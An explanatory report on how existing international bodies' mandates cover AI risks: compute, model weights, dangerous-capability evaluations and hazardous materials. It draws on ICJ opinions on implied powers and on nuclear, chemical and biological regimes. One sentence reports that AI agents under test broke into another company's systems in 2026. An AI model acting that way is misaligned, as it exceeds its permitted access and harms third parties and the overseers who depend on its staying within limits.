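# Which international bodies have authority over AI risks, and how to find the gaps and overlaps

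## What gives an international body authority over an AI risk

States have never founded an international organisation to govern advanced artificial intelligence, but some of the bodies they founded for other purposes have authority over some of its risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material that someone might misuse with a model's help. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the response to epidemics, including any that might start in a laboratory. Informal groups of governments agree which chips and software need an export licence, and the European Union writes rules that bind AI companies directly. Anyone drafting a new AI agreement needs to know what these bodies are already authorised to do. Otherwise the agreement may repeat their work or rely on them for something none of them has the power to do.

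A body's *mandate* is the set of tasks and powers that states have given it, in its founding treaty or by later decisions. There is a *gap* where no body has a mandate for some part of a risk, or where the body that has one lacks the power, members or means to carry it out. There is an *overlap* where two or more bodies have a mandate for the same thing.

### What there is to govern

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible work of international bodies into eight functions, from safety research to controlling AI inputs. The only existing example it gives of controlling inputs is national export controls on semiconductors, and it reports little oversight or certification anywhere. Much has changed since then, but three things that such bodies might control or check still appear in nearly every proposal: compute, model weights and dangerous-capability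 evaluations.

*Compute* means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation they perform. An authority can measure both. An inspector could count the chips in a building by serial number, and the calculation in a training run can be worked out from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. A law can impose duties on training runs above a set number of operations. Governments can also restrict who buys the chips, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had done with sales to China by the time Ho and colleagues wrote, and an inspector could compare a data centre's declared work with its logs and electricity use. However, Ho and colleagues cite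 estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a threshold that catches today's leading models will soon miss equally capable ones.

*Model weights* are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Because weights are information, they are much harder to police than chips. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. An authority could count the authorised copies and the sites that hold them. It could also restrict publishing the weights or transferring them across borders, and inspect the developer's security, checking who has access, how the company stores the file and whether anyone has copied it out. These controls have to come early, because nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone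 may download, once a developer has published it.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause grave harm. Testers choose a harm, such as an intrusion into a power company's network, and break the path towards it into tasks. They give the model those tasks, sometimes with the developer's safeguards switched off, and compare its score with a specialist's or with a danger level set beforehand. In another design, one group attempts a task with the model and a second group attempts it without, and the difference in their results measures how much the model helped. An authority could count the tests a developer has run, forbid the release of untested models, or send in its own testers. But a test is an activity rather than an object, and a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Testers also need access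 to the model, which requires either the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to grant it.

### Conferred and implied powers

A state can take up a new subject without anyone's permission, but an international organisation may do only what its member states have empowered it to do, expressly or by necessary implication. This is the rule of *conferred powers*. So even if AI chips became dangerous, the IAEA could not start counting them unless something its members had agreed to gave it that power.

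The standard statement of the second half of the rule, on implied powers, comes from a case about injured staff. In December 1948, after several of its agents had been harmed on mission, the United Nations General Assembly asked whether the UN could bring an international claim against the state responsible. The UN Charter does not settle the point. The International Court of Justice answered in an advisory opinion, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). It said that a state has all the rights and duties recognised by international law, but an organisation's rights and duties "must depend upon its purposes and functions", as specified or implied in its founding documents and developed in practice. The UN's functions included sending people into dangerous places. The court reasoned that an agent who had to rely on his own government for protection would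 lose his independence, and that his government might choose not to act. It concluded that the UN had to be able to claim on his behalf, and held that power "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

All fifteen judges accepted that the UN could claim for damage to itself. Four of them rejected its power to claim for damage to the victim, so the implied power was disputed even in its best-known case.

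Two smaller findings in the opinion bear on the design of any new body. First, fifty states, which then made up most of the international community, could create an organisation whose legal existence and capacity to bring a claim other states had to accept. The judges did not suggest that the fifty could also empower it to give those other states orders. Second, where both the UN and the victim's own state had a claim, the International Court of Justice found no rule that put either one first, and left them to settle the matter by agreement. Most overlaps between international bodies that get settled are still settled this way.

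An international body has an implied power only if that power is "essential", not merely useful. Forty-seven years later, in a case about the WHO, the judges showed how strict this test is.

### The WHO asks about nuclear weapons

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body of member states, decided to ask the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would, given the health and environmental effects, breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026), a physicians' organisation had campaigned on the health effects while a lawyers' organisation pressed the UN General Assembly to ask a question of its own. The General Assembly did so in December 1994, by 78 votes to 43 with 38 abstentions, asking more broadly whether international law ever permits the threat or use of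 nuclear weapons.

Weeramantry (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, recounts that the WHO's own legal counsel warned the delegates that the health effects of nuclear weapons fell "squarely within the mandate", but that neither the lawfulness of using the weapons nor referring that issue to the Court did. The delegates voted by secret ballot, 73 to 40, to refer it anyway.

The Assembly based its case for standing on prevention. WHO studies had found that no health service in the world could do much for the victims of even one nuclear weapon. The Assembly reasoned in its resolution that this left only prevention, which requires clarity about whether the law allows the weapon's use. It tied this to four functions in the WHO's constitution: to direct international health work, to propose conventions on health matters, to report on preventive techniques, and "generally to take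 all necessary action" towards the highest possible level of health for everyone. The argument is good, but almost any agency could make it about almost any catastrophe, and this seems to have worried the majority.

In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice declined, by eleven votes to three, to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons is lawful. A specialised agency (an autonomous organisation, like the WHO, that an agreement links to the UN) can get an advisory opinion only if it is authorised to ask, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO met the first two conditions but failed the third, because the judges distinguished the effects of nuclear weapons from their legality. The WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, or of any other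 hazardous activity, and may take preventive measures to protect people's health. Its authority to do this does not depend on whether the activity is lawful, since the burns and radiation sickness are the same either way. The WHO could take only the preventive measures that its listed functions already covered.

On implied powers, the judges wrote that international organisations "do not, unlike States, possess a general competence", and that authority over the legality of nuclear weapons was not a necessary implication of a constitution about health. They also argued that the UN has general powers while its agencies have powers over particular sectors, and that the use of force and disarmament belong to the UN. If an agency could address the legality of a weapon simply because the weapon affected its objectives, the idea of a specialised agency would lose nearly all its meaning.

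The judges accepted that members can, in principle, widen a mandate through later practice, if that practice shows that they agree on how to read their treaty. They found that many of the WHO's earlier resolutions dealt with the effects of nuclear war, but none dealt with its legality. One contested resolution could not amount to such a practice, and following the correct voting procedure could not give the WHO a power it lacked. The General Assembly had "welcomed" the WHO's request, but political support does not confer competence.

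On the same day, the International Court of Justice accepted jurisdiction over the General Assembly's question in *Legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons* (1996). The court could therefore consider the subject, but the WHO was the wrong body to raise it.

The three dissenters gave differing reasons. Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, thought that the majority had misread the question. The WHO wanted to know whether its members would break their duties under its own constitution, and an organisation can surely ask what its members owe it. He also pointed out that the majority had implicitly answered the question it claimed not to be answering, because holding that the WHO has no competence over the legality of nuclear weapons implies that its constitution places no duty on members to refrain from using them. Koroma (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of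 Judge Koroma*, thought that the scale of the medical disaster was enough to give the WHO competence, and wrote that the majority's finding "borders on the unreal".

Weeramantry gave the fullest reply, and the one most relevant to mapping mandates. He argued that agencies' responsibilities can overlap even though each agency's powers are limited. For example, nuclear waste may concern both the WHO and the IAEA, and aircraft ventilation may concern both the WHO and the civil aviation agency. He pointed out that the WHO had called for a rapid prohibition of chemical and biological weapons in 1970, apparently without anyone objecting that it had exceeded its powers. He also argued that a weapon's legality makes a practical difference, because a health agency has more to prepare for if the law permits the weapon.

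Weeramantry may well be right about overlap, and the majority's claim that legality makes no difference to health planning is not its strongest argument. But even on his generous reading, the WHO's health mandate did not cover the weapons themselves. He wrote that the WHO was only asking for information, and conceded that a regulatory framework for nuclear weapons "would be beyond its competence".

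An interest in a risk's effects does not give an international body authority over its cause. The 1996 opinion is advisory and decided only who may ask a question, but its reasoning applies to any organisation with a limited mandate. If a group uses an AI model to design a pathogen, the WHO has authority to help states prepare for the outbreak and to coordinate the medical response. States would have to give it further powers before it could demand the model's weights or order the developer to run a test, however many lives the test might save.

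Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, makes a similar distinction about the UN's work on AI. In an opinion piece for the news site PassBlue, he argues that the UN treats AI as something that societies receive, and has no meaningful presence where companies build, test and release the models. This is a fair description of what the UN does, if a sweeping one. A specialised agency may lack the legal power to address the cause of a risk, but the UN itself has the wide remit that the judges described, so its absence is due more to politics than to law.

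### Four kinds of body

An international body's authority comes from the powers conferred on it. Its type determines what it can do to a state or a company.

A *treaty organisation*, such as the IAEA or the WHO, is a legal entity in its own right, and its members have binding duties. The strongest can carry out inspections. IAEA inspectors, for example, work inside nuclear facilities under agreements that the states concerned have accepted. Many others can only advise and coordinate. Both kinds deal directly with states, and reach a company through the government whose law it must obey.

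Export controls mostly run through *informal arrangements*. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, a few dozen governments agree on lists of sensitive goods and technology, and each then controls exports under its own law. Because the arrangement is not a treaty, it has no conferred powers to exceed, but it also has no inspectors and no penalties for governments that are slow to act. Only national authorities can act against a company that breaks the rules.

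A *network of national agencies* is looser still, though its members may know far more about AI than any treaty organisation does. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test leading models, and agencies like these can agree on methods or run tests together. The network gives its members no powers beyond those they have at home. Accascina notes that both agencies test under voluntary agreements with developers, which a developer can decline to renew.

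The European Union is the only major *supranational regulator* of AI. Its member states have transferred part of their law-making power to it, so an EU regulation such as the AI Act binds companies directly, including foreign ones that sell in the EU. The European Commission, its executive, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. The EU too has only the powers its members confer on it, and national security remains their responsibility. Its 27 members do not include the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models.

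These distinctions became pressing in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as METR, a testing organisation, reported in August, and proposals for a new international agreement gathered support. Accascina describes a different shock: the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then restored access for about a hundred American institutions two weeks later, while European officials complained of their dependence on the United States. He proposes a small UN unit to which laboratories would submit their models voluntarily, much as they already do in London and Washington. Such a unit could start work without a new treaty, but states would have to grant it the power if they wanted it to test a model over the developer's objection.

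## How to test whether a body covers a given AI risk

The WHO had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years but had no authority over whether states could legally use them. A list of organisations that "work on" AI would hide the same distinction between studying a subject and having authority over it. Anyone mapping mandates therefore needs to record what each body governs and what it may do about it.

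### The coverage grid

A *coverage grid* is a table that separates what a body might govern from what it might do. The four rows are the things to govern: compute, model weights, dangerous capabilities and hazardous materials (nuclear, chemical and biological materials that someone might misuse with a model's help). The six columns are the things a body might do, from setting rules to enforcing them. Each of the 24 cells below gives an example of what a body with authority there could do.

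| | Set rules | Collect declarations and incident reports | Inspect | Restrict transfers | Respond to emergencies | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Fix the size of training run at which duties begin | Keep a register of large data centres | Count chips and check logs | License chip exports | Arrange the shutdown of a data centre | Fine an operator or stop its chip supply |
| Model weights | Set security standards for storage | Receive reports of theft | Check who can open the file | Forbid publication or transfer abroad | Warn other states and trace stolen copies | Penalise a developer that leaves weights unprotected |
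| Dangerous capabilities | Decide which tests a developer must run | Collect test results and reports of misuse | Send in its own testers | Limit who abroad may use a model | Coordinate governments while a model is doing harm | Block a release |
| Hazardous materials | Set rules for handling | Collect accounts of stocks | Visit plants and laboratories | License exports | Coordinate the response to a leak or an outbreak | Penalise a state that breaks the rules |

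When filling in the grid, it is better to copy the wording of a body's documents than to write "yes" or "no". A plain "yes" under incident reports would make a duty with a deadline and a penalty look the same as a duty with neither. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for national law, in a dataset that includes 144 governing bodies. For the duty to report a serious incident, it records separately who receives the report, what event triggers it, how soon the company must send it, and what happens if the company does not. It copies the trigger and the deadline word for word, and enters "Not specified" where the law does not address a point.

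### Five questions to put to each body

1. Does its mandate include the subject? The answer may be in the founding treaty's definitions, its statement of purpose or a later decision by the members.
2. Does its mandate include the function? A body may have the power to collect reports on something and no power to inspect it.
3. Whom does it bind? The answer may be states, companies or nobody.
4. Are the states that host frontier developers members? In practice this means the United States and China first of all.
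5. Does it have the staff, the money and the access to do the work?

Testing in this order saves effort because if the subject is outside the body's mandate, the remaining tests hardly matter, unless the body has an implied power. If the body covers the subject and has the necessary function but lacks money, its members can fix that without a new treaty.

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) have already coded fifteen AI instruments and institutions by whom they admit and how much of their institutional structure is in place. In their sample, the bodies that screen members for shared values lean towards rights and safety, while those open to every state give more weight to development. Someone looking for a safety mandate will therefore often find it in a body that China has not joined.

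Their score for machinery runs from 0 to 5, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU's AI Act gets 5. The score helps answer the question about means, but only partly, because it gives a point for any budget, even an inadequate one, and none for access to companies. The AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, score 4, though no state or company is legally required to follow them.

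### A reactor next to a data centre

Technology companies have begun to buy nuclear power for their data centres. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) mentions a deal that Microsoft announced in 2024 and a similar one from Meta in January 2026. If a company puts a reactor beside a hall full of AI chips, how much of the site does the IAEA have authority over?

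The IAEA's mandate covers nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, so it includes the reactor and its fuel but not the chips the reactor powers. Using nuclear electricity doesn't bring the chips within the mandate, because the same would then be true of every appliance on a grid with a nuclear power station. The rule on implied powers doesn't bring them in either, since an inspector can check that nobody has diverted the fuel without knowing what the electricity is for. The IAEA would come closest to AI if the operator used a model to help run the reactor. As part of the control system, that model would be relevant to the agency's advice on reactor safety, but the models being trained next door would not.

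The IAEA's functions include publishing safety standards for reactors, receiving governments' accounts of their nuclear material, sending inspectors and helping in emergencies. It does not restrict transfers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that states and arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group handle export controls, and that controls on compute would likewise depend on states acting together, beyond the mandate of any governing body. The IAEA also has little enforcement power. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do.

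The IAEA's inspection agreements bind states, not companies. The United States and China are both members, but as recognised nuclear-weapon states they accept inspection only at civil facilities they have offered for it, so inspectors may never visit a reactor in Virginia. The agency's means, like its subject, are limited to nuclear material. It trains its inspectors to measure uranium and plutonium, and they have a right to go where that material is, but they could not ask for a training log, even at a site that also housed servers.

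So the IAEA gets an entry in five of the six cells for hazardous materials, but these cover only nuclear material, and the entry under enforcement is weak. It gets no entries for compute. No international inspector has the authority to count the chips, even if the two halves of the site share a fence and an owner.

People who want "an IAEA for AI" often mean a new agency modeled on the IAEA, not a larger role for the IAEA itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such an agency. It answers the objection that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software by arguing that although the trained model may be intangible, developing it takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. This is a good reply for the compute row of the grid, but it doesn't help with the weights row, where inspectors would have to guard the intangible model itself.

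### Four kinds of gap

A cell may be empty because no body has a *mandate*. The plainest sign is that no body's treaty or later decisions mention the subject. The gap is easier to miss when they mention the subject but define it too narrowly. In a 1967 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would follow an orbital path but come down on its target before completing a circuit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an object is not "in orbit" until it has gone round once, so the missile did not breach the treaty. The Soviet Union did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until 1979. The Institute sees a similar danger in AI rules that rest on compute thresholds or on the term "frontier AI". A ban on exporting chips might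 also leave a foreign company free to rent the same chips over the internet.

In other cases a body has a mandate for the subject but no *power* to do what the column requires. The verbs in the mandate usually show this. If members have asked a body to "encourage", "promote" or "facilitate", it cannot compel anyone to act. A body with power has a treaty in which states accept duties ("shall declare") and grant rights ("shall have access").

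A body may have both mandate and power but lack the members that matter. The test is to compare its list of parties with the list of states where frontier developers train and store their models. A list of signatories is not enough, because a state that has signed a treaty without ratifying it is not yet bound by its duties. Reservations, by which a state accepts a treaty except for certain clauses, also need checking.

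Finally, a body may lack the *means*. The evidence is in budgets, staffing tables, auditors' reports and agreements on access to sites. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, was an extreme case. When Guey and colleagues described it in June 2026, it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but nobody had settled who would fund it or make its decisions.

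The cures differ. More money will not let the IAEA count chips, and a new treaty is a slow way to hire inspectors.

### Three kinds of overlap

Two bodies in one cell may *support* each other. You can tell because one refers to the other's work or accepts it as proof. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports on an April 2026 meeting where officials and other specialists discussed how AI rules fit together. One proposal was to publish tables that match a national framework to the main international ones, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and a management standard from the standards bodies ISO and IEC. A company could then see that complying with one set of rules largely satisfies the others.

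Bodies *duplicate* each other when they ask for the same thing separately. Their documents contain similar duties with different definitions, forms and deadlines, and don't cross-reference each other. Some participants at the meeting complained that organisations put effort into reconciling these duties instead of improving their practices, and that this burdens small organisations and public bodies most.

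Two rules *conflict* when nobody can obey both. For example, a safety agency might require a developer to give every member state its full test results, while an export-control law forbids sending some of those results to some of those states. Drafters who foresee a conflict usually include a clause on which rule prevails, so it helps to search for phrases like "notwithstanding" and "without prejudice to". Rules can also differ without conflicting. One speaker at the April meeting distinguished real divergence from apparent divergence, which arises when governments are moving in the same direction at different speeds.

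Overlap may also be deliberate. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI governance should not be consolidated, because a network of many bodies can keep up with the technology better. This argument is more persuasive for research and standards, where a second opinion is useful, than for emergencies, where people need to know whom to call.

### What the published maps measure

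Several groups have already mapped AI governance. Their results look contradictory in places, mostly because they measured different things.

In their early attempt, Ho and colleagues judged whether each of eight functions would serve each of four objectives, such as spreading beneficial technology and managing geopolitical risk. Monitoring compliance, for instance, got a "yes" for geopolitical risk and a "maybe" for safe development. They also listed the existing international efforts for each function. They left five of the eight functions blank, including monitoring compliance, but listed four bodies, among them the OECD and the UN's telecommunications agency, under building consensus on opportunities and risks. The map groups compute, models and data together as "inputs", so it cannot show that a body controls chips but not weights. Ho and colleagues also left open whether new or existing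 organisations should fill the blanks.

*Global Governance of AI*, a map by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, divides the field into seven "building blocks", including red lines, safety standards, emergency response and compliance mechanisms. It grades what each existing initiative offers on a topic as nonexistent, insufficient or sufficient. It lists no initiatives for emergency response or compliance mechanisms. The page is undated but predates the UN's scientific panel on AI, which it calls "forthcoming".

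Both maps show that no international body monitors compliance. Because they were made using different methods, this finding is fairly solid for worldwide bodies, but it would be wrong for the European Union, where the European Commission has powers over developers. The blank for emergency response can be right only if AI initiatives alone count. The WHO would coordinate the response to an outbreak whether or not an AI model had helped cause it, and a map of AI institutions will always miss this kind of authority.

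*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assesses nine policy areas against four reasons for states to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to escape strict rules, governments that differ in their capacity to regulate, and national standards that don't fit together. It finds a strong case for cooperation on overseeing compute providers, tracing the origin of content, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and setting protocols for risk management. The case is weaker or mixed for data privacy, the origin of data, the distribution of chips and the reduction of bias. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that took part in the work, concludes that governments should handle these last four areas nationally or through less extensive international arrangements.

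Chip distribution ranks low even though governments already restrict chip exports. A government may restrict them for its own security and gain little from handing the job to a world body. The ranking's nine areas omit hazardous materials and the security of model weights, which both matter here. The ranking also measures benefits more than drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same four reasons for coordination but also lists drawbacks, including long negotiations, less room for governments to experiment and limits on national sovereignty. Even a strong case for international evaluation of models doesn't show that any body has the authority to carry it out.

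Two mapping efforts from 2026 are more detailed. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil-society groups, published *Decoding AI Governance* jointly with Microsoft, and it was discussed at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe. Its "stack" sorts instruments from the most abstract, such as declarations by many governments, to the most technical, such as industry standards. The number of layers grew from eight to fifteen between 2020 and 2025. Its "map" plots the layers against topics such as transparency and safety, so readers can spot a topic with many laws but few standards. Another tool shows which instruments build on which.

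The stack places texts by how detailed they are, not by whether anyone can enforce them. Partnership on AI also acknowledges that its map leaves out important developments in particular sectors. Participants at the meeting asked for a view by sector, constant updating, and a way to show institutions whose role changes, such as a safety institute that moves from watching for new risks towards enforcement. For the risks in the coverage grid, the missing sectors are the worst fault, because the IAEA and the WHO are both sector bodies.

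Sabbah and Uziel, writing for the legal site Lawfare, borrow a three-layer scheme from internet governance. They place institutions on an infrastructure layer (chips, data centres and energy), a logical layer (models and software) or a social layer (how people use them). The first two correspond roughly to the grid's rows for compute and weights. But the scheme has no columns, so a body that publishes reports on data centres would appear on the same layer as one that could close them. Sabbah and Uziel also notice that the largest companies work on every layer at once and that no single organisation can cover everything those companies do, both of which the grid can hide.

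Academic studies cover far more bodies but examine each in less detail. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith maps the growth of AI governance from 2015 to 2024 and treats it as a *regime complex*, a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject with none ranked above the rest. According to Guey and colleagues, a later study by Geith and two co-authors coded more than a hundred institutions and found that most were in Europe and only weakly specialised by function. This is consistent with the crowding that Ho and colleagues had found in one column.

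A table that pairs gaps in AI governance with existing models is also easy to misread. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes one, which pairs the lack of a shared way to classify AI risks with the IAEA's scale for rating nuclear accidents. That scale may be a good template, but it gives the IAEA no authority to rate an AI accident.

### The dispute over gaps in environmental law

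An empty cell in a map of which bodies cover which risks may not be a fault, though people who make such maps tend to assume it is. Governments argued about this at length in environmental law. In May 2018 the UN General Assembly voted, by 143 to 5 with 7 abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a "technical and evidence-based" report on possible gaps in that law. France had introduced the resolution under the title "Towards a Global Pact for the Environment", which already proposed a remedy.

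The UN Secretary-General's *Gaps in international environmental law and environment-related instruments* (2018) defines a gap as a "lacuna, void, defect or deficiency". A gap can lie within an agreement, between agreements that overlap or conflict, or where there is no regulation at all. By this definition almost any shortcoming is a gap, including an overlap or a lack of money. International environmental law has more than 500 agreements. The Secretary-General found that it had no overarching set of principles, that its institutions were poorly coordinated, and that implementation was weak in countries short of laws, funds and technology. He suggested that a single comprehensive treaty could bring the principles together.

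Delegates met in Nairobi in January 2019 to discuss the report, and *Summary of the First Substantive Session* (Doran, Bullon-Cassis and Jones, 2019) records what they said. The United States called the report "not fully objective nor an accurate reference text", biased towards a pact, and said that many of the supposed gaps were intentional decisions by the states that had negotiated the treaties. Egypt also attributed the deficiencies to the choices of sovereign states. Belize complained that the report had exceeded its General Assembly mandate. Mexico thought that fragmented law reflected the variety of environmental problems, and Russia thought fragmentation was necessary for reaching any agreement. Argentina accepted that there were shortcomings but said they lay in implementation, where existing institutions could deal with them. Iraq and Cameroon thought the report had missed some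 gaps, and Iraq gave the example of protecting the environment in areas affected by armed conflict.

Some of these governments had an obvious interest in avoiding a new treaty, and deliberately leaving a river out of a treaty does nothing to reduce its pollution. But the American objection is still useful for mapping gaps, because states that have refused to give a body some power will probably refuse again, whereas states that never considered it might agree. The grid should therefore record why a cell is empty, as far as the negotiating records and the treaty's exclusions show it. For example, the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so the gap for military AI in EU law is deliberate.

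Norway's delegate added that gaps inside an existing agreement are for its parties to deal with, while other gaps are open to a new negotiation. If the IAEA runs short of inspectors, for example, its members have to approve the money for more, and the drafters of an AI treaty can only ask them to.

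## How responsibility for hazardous materials is divided

Nuclear, chemical and biological materials make up the bottom row of the coverage grid, where international bodies have far more authority than in the other three rows. States began dividing this work in the 1950s. Some of the bodies they created cover one type of material, while others cover one kind of actor, one stage in a substance's life, or one mode of transport. None of the founding texts mentions AI models, but the record shows how well each way of dividing the work has worked over time.

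### Nuclear material

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires all its members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept *safeguards*. These are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, to weapons.

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. The operator of a plant measures the material that comes in and goes out, and the government passes the figures to the IAEA. The operator also measures everything in the plant, usually once a year. A plant that began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg and shipped 60 kg should have 90 kg left. If the operator finds only 89.2 kg, the other 0.8 kg is "material unaccounted for". It may be stuck inside a pipe, the scales may be slightly off, or somebody may have taken it.

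IAEA inspectors then check the figures. They compare the plant's ledgers with the government's reports, count and weigh containers, measure the radiation they give off, and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a storage area.

The IAEA judges how much missing material matters using the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it is still in spent fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched uranium, which would need much more work. These time limits largely determine how often inspectors visit.

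The method is weaker at very large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also monitors these plants continuously.

Accounting also cannot detect material that a government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly at sites they had been visiting. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access at short notice, but only in states that choose to accept it.

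*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) uses Iran as an example of how the system responds to a violation. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

The definition of nuclear material sets a clear limit on what the agency's safeguards cover, but it excludes many dangerous radioactive substances. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and passed the glowing caesium inside around their friends and families. Four people died. The IAEA helped Brazil respond to the emergency, but its safeguards do not cover caesium, because nobody can make a nuclear explosion with it. The agency has since published a legally non-binding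 code of conduct on such sources. In the grid, caesium would therefore have entries for setting rules and for emergencies, but none for inspection.

### Toxic chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. The treaty had 193 members in November 2026, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. States modelled the OPCW on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note. But the OPCW could not track materials the way the IAEA does, because industry makes millions of tonnes of toxic chemicals and no inspectorate could account for them all.

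The drafters solved this by making the ban much broader than the inspections. Under the treaty, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally keep chlorine, but putting it in a bomb is illegal. The OPCW's routine inspections depend instead on lists called *schedules*, which rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them.

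| | Examples | What a state must declare | What the OPCW routinely inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: hardly any peaceful use | Sarin, VX, ricin, saxitoxin | Any facility making them for defensive research; other facilities making more than 100 g a year | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Sites handling more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Sites handling more than ten times those amounts |
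| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Sites with a plant making more than 30 tonnes a year | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year |

A state may hold no more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. It must also declare large plants that make other organic chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them. The inspectors check that the plant makes what the government has declared and that nobody is producing Schedule 1 chemicals there.

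A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in that country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. On paper this is a stronger power than most inspectorates have, but no member used it in the treaty's first quarter-century. A mistaken accusation would embarrass the member that made it, and even a correct one might reveal how that member got its information.

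The lists can also fall behind. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent not on any schedule. It was still banned, because the treaty defines chemical weapons broadly, but there was a gap in declaration and inspection. The OPCW's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year. Most treaties are updated more slowly, but this change came only after an attack.

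The system has been most successful at eliminating the stockpiles that governments declared. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023.

### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which has roughly 190 members, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, and each member polices itself. Its only permanent staff work in a support unit in Geneva. The unit has three permanent posts and a fourth that members have approved only until 2027, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

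Members have also agreed to submit annual returns covering subjects such as their high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. CBW Events (2025), which reports daily from the treaty's meetings, counted 117 returns for the year by December, a record for the sixth year in a row. More than a third of members had still not submitted one. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union, which had a veto, secretly developed biological weapons despite being one of the treaty's main sponsors. Wasil and colleagues point out that the world learned of this from defectors.

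Biological materials are harder to track than nuclear ones, partly for physical reasons. The IAEA can treat the loss of 8 kg of plutonium as a warning sign because plutonium does not reproduce. Someone who steals a trace of a bacterial culture can grow more, and the laboratory's stock will look the same as before. Inspecting equipment is also of little help, since a fermenter that could make a weapon may only ever be used to make vaccines.

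Politics accounts for much of the remaining difference between the biological and chemical weapons treaties. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute the American objection to worries about companies' proprietary information. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had faced the same worry from the chemical industry and found rules that the industry could accept.

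International inspectors monitor at least one germ, the smallpox virus. WHO teams visit the two laboratories, in Atlanta and Siberia, that hold its last official stocks. Governments agreed to these visits as part of the campaign that eradicated the disease, but the agreement does not give the WHO the right to enter laboratories that work on anthrax.

### The talks on verifying the biological ban

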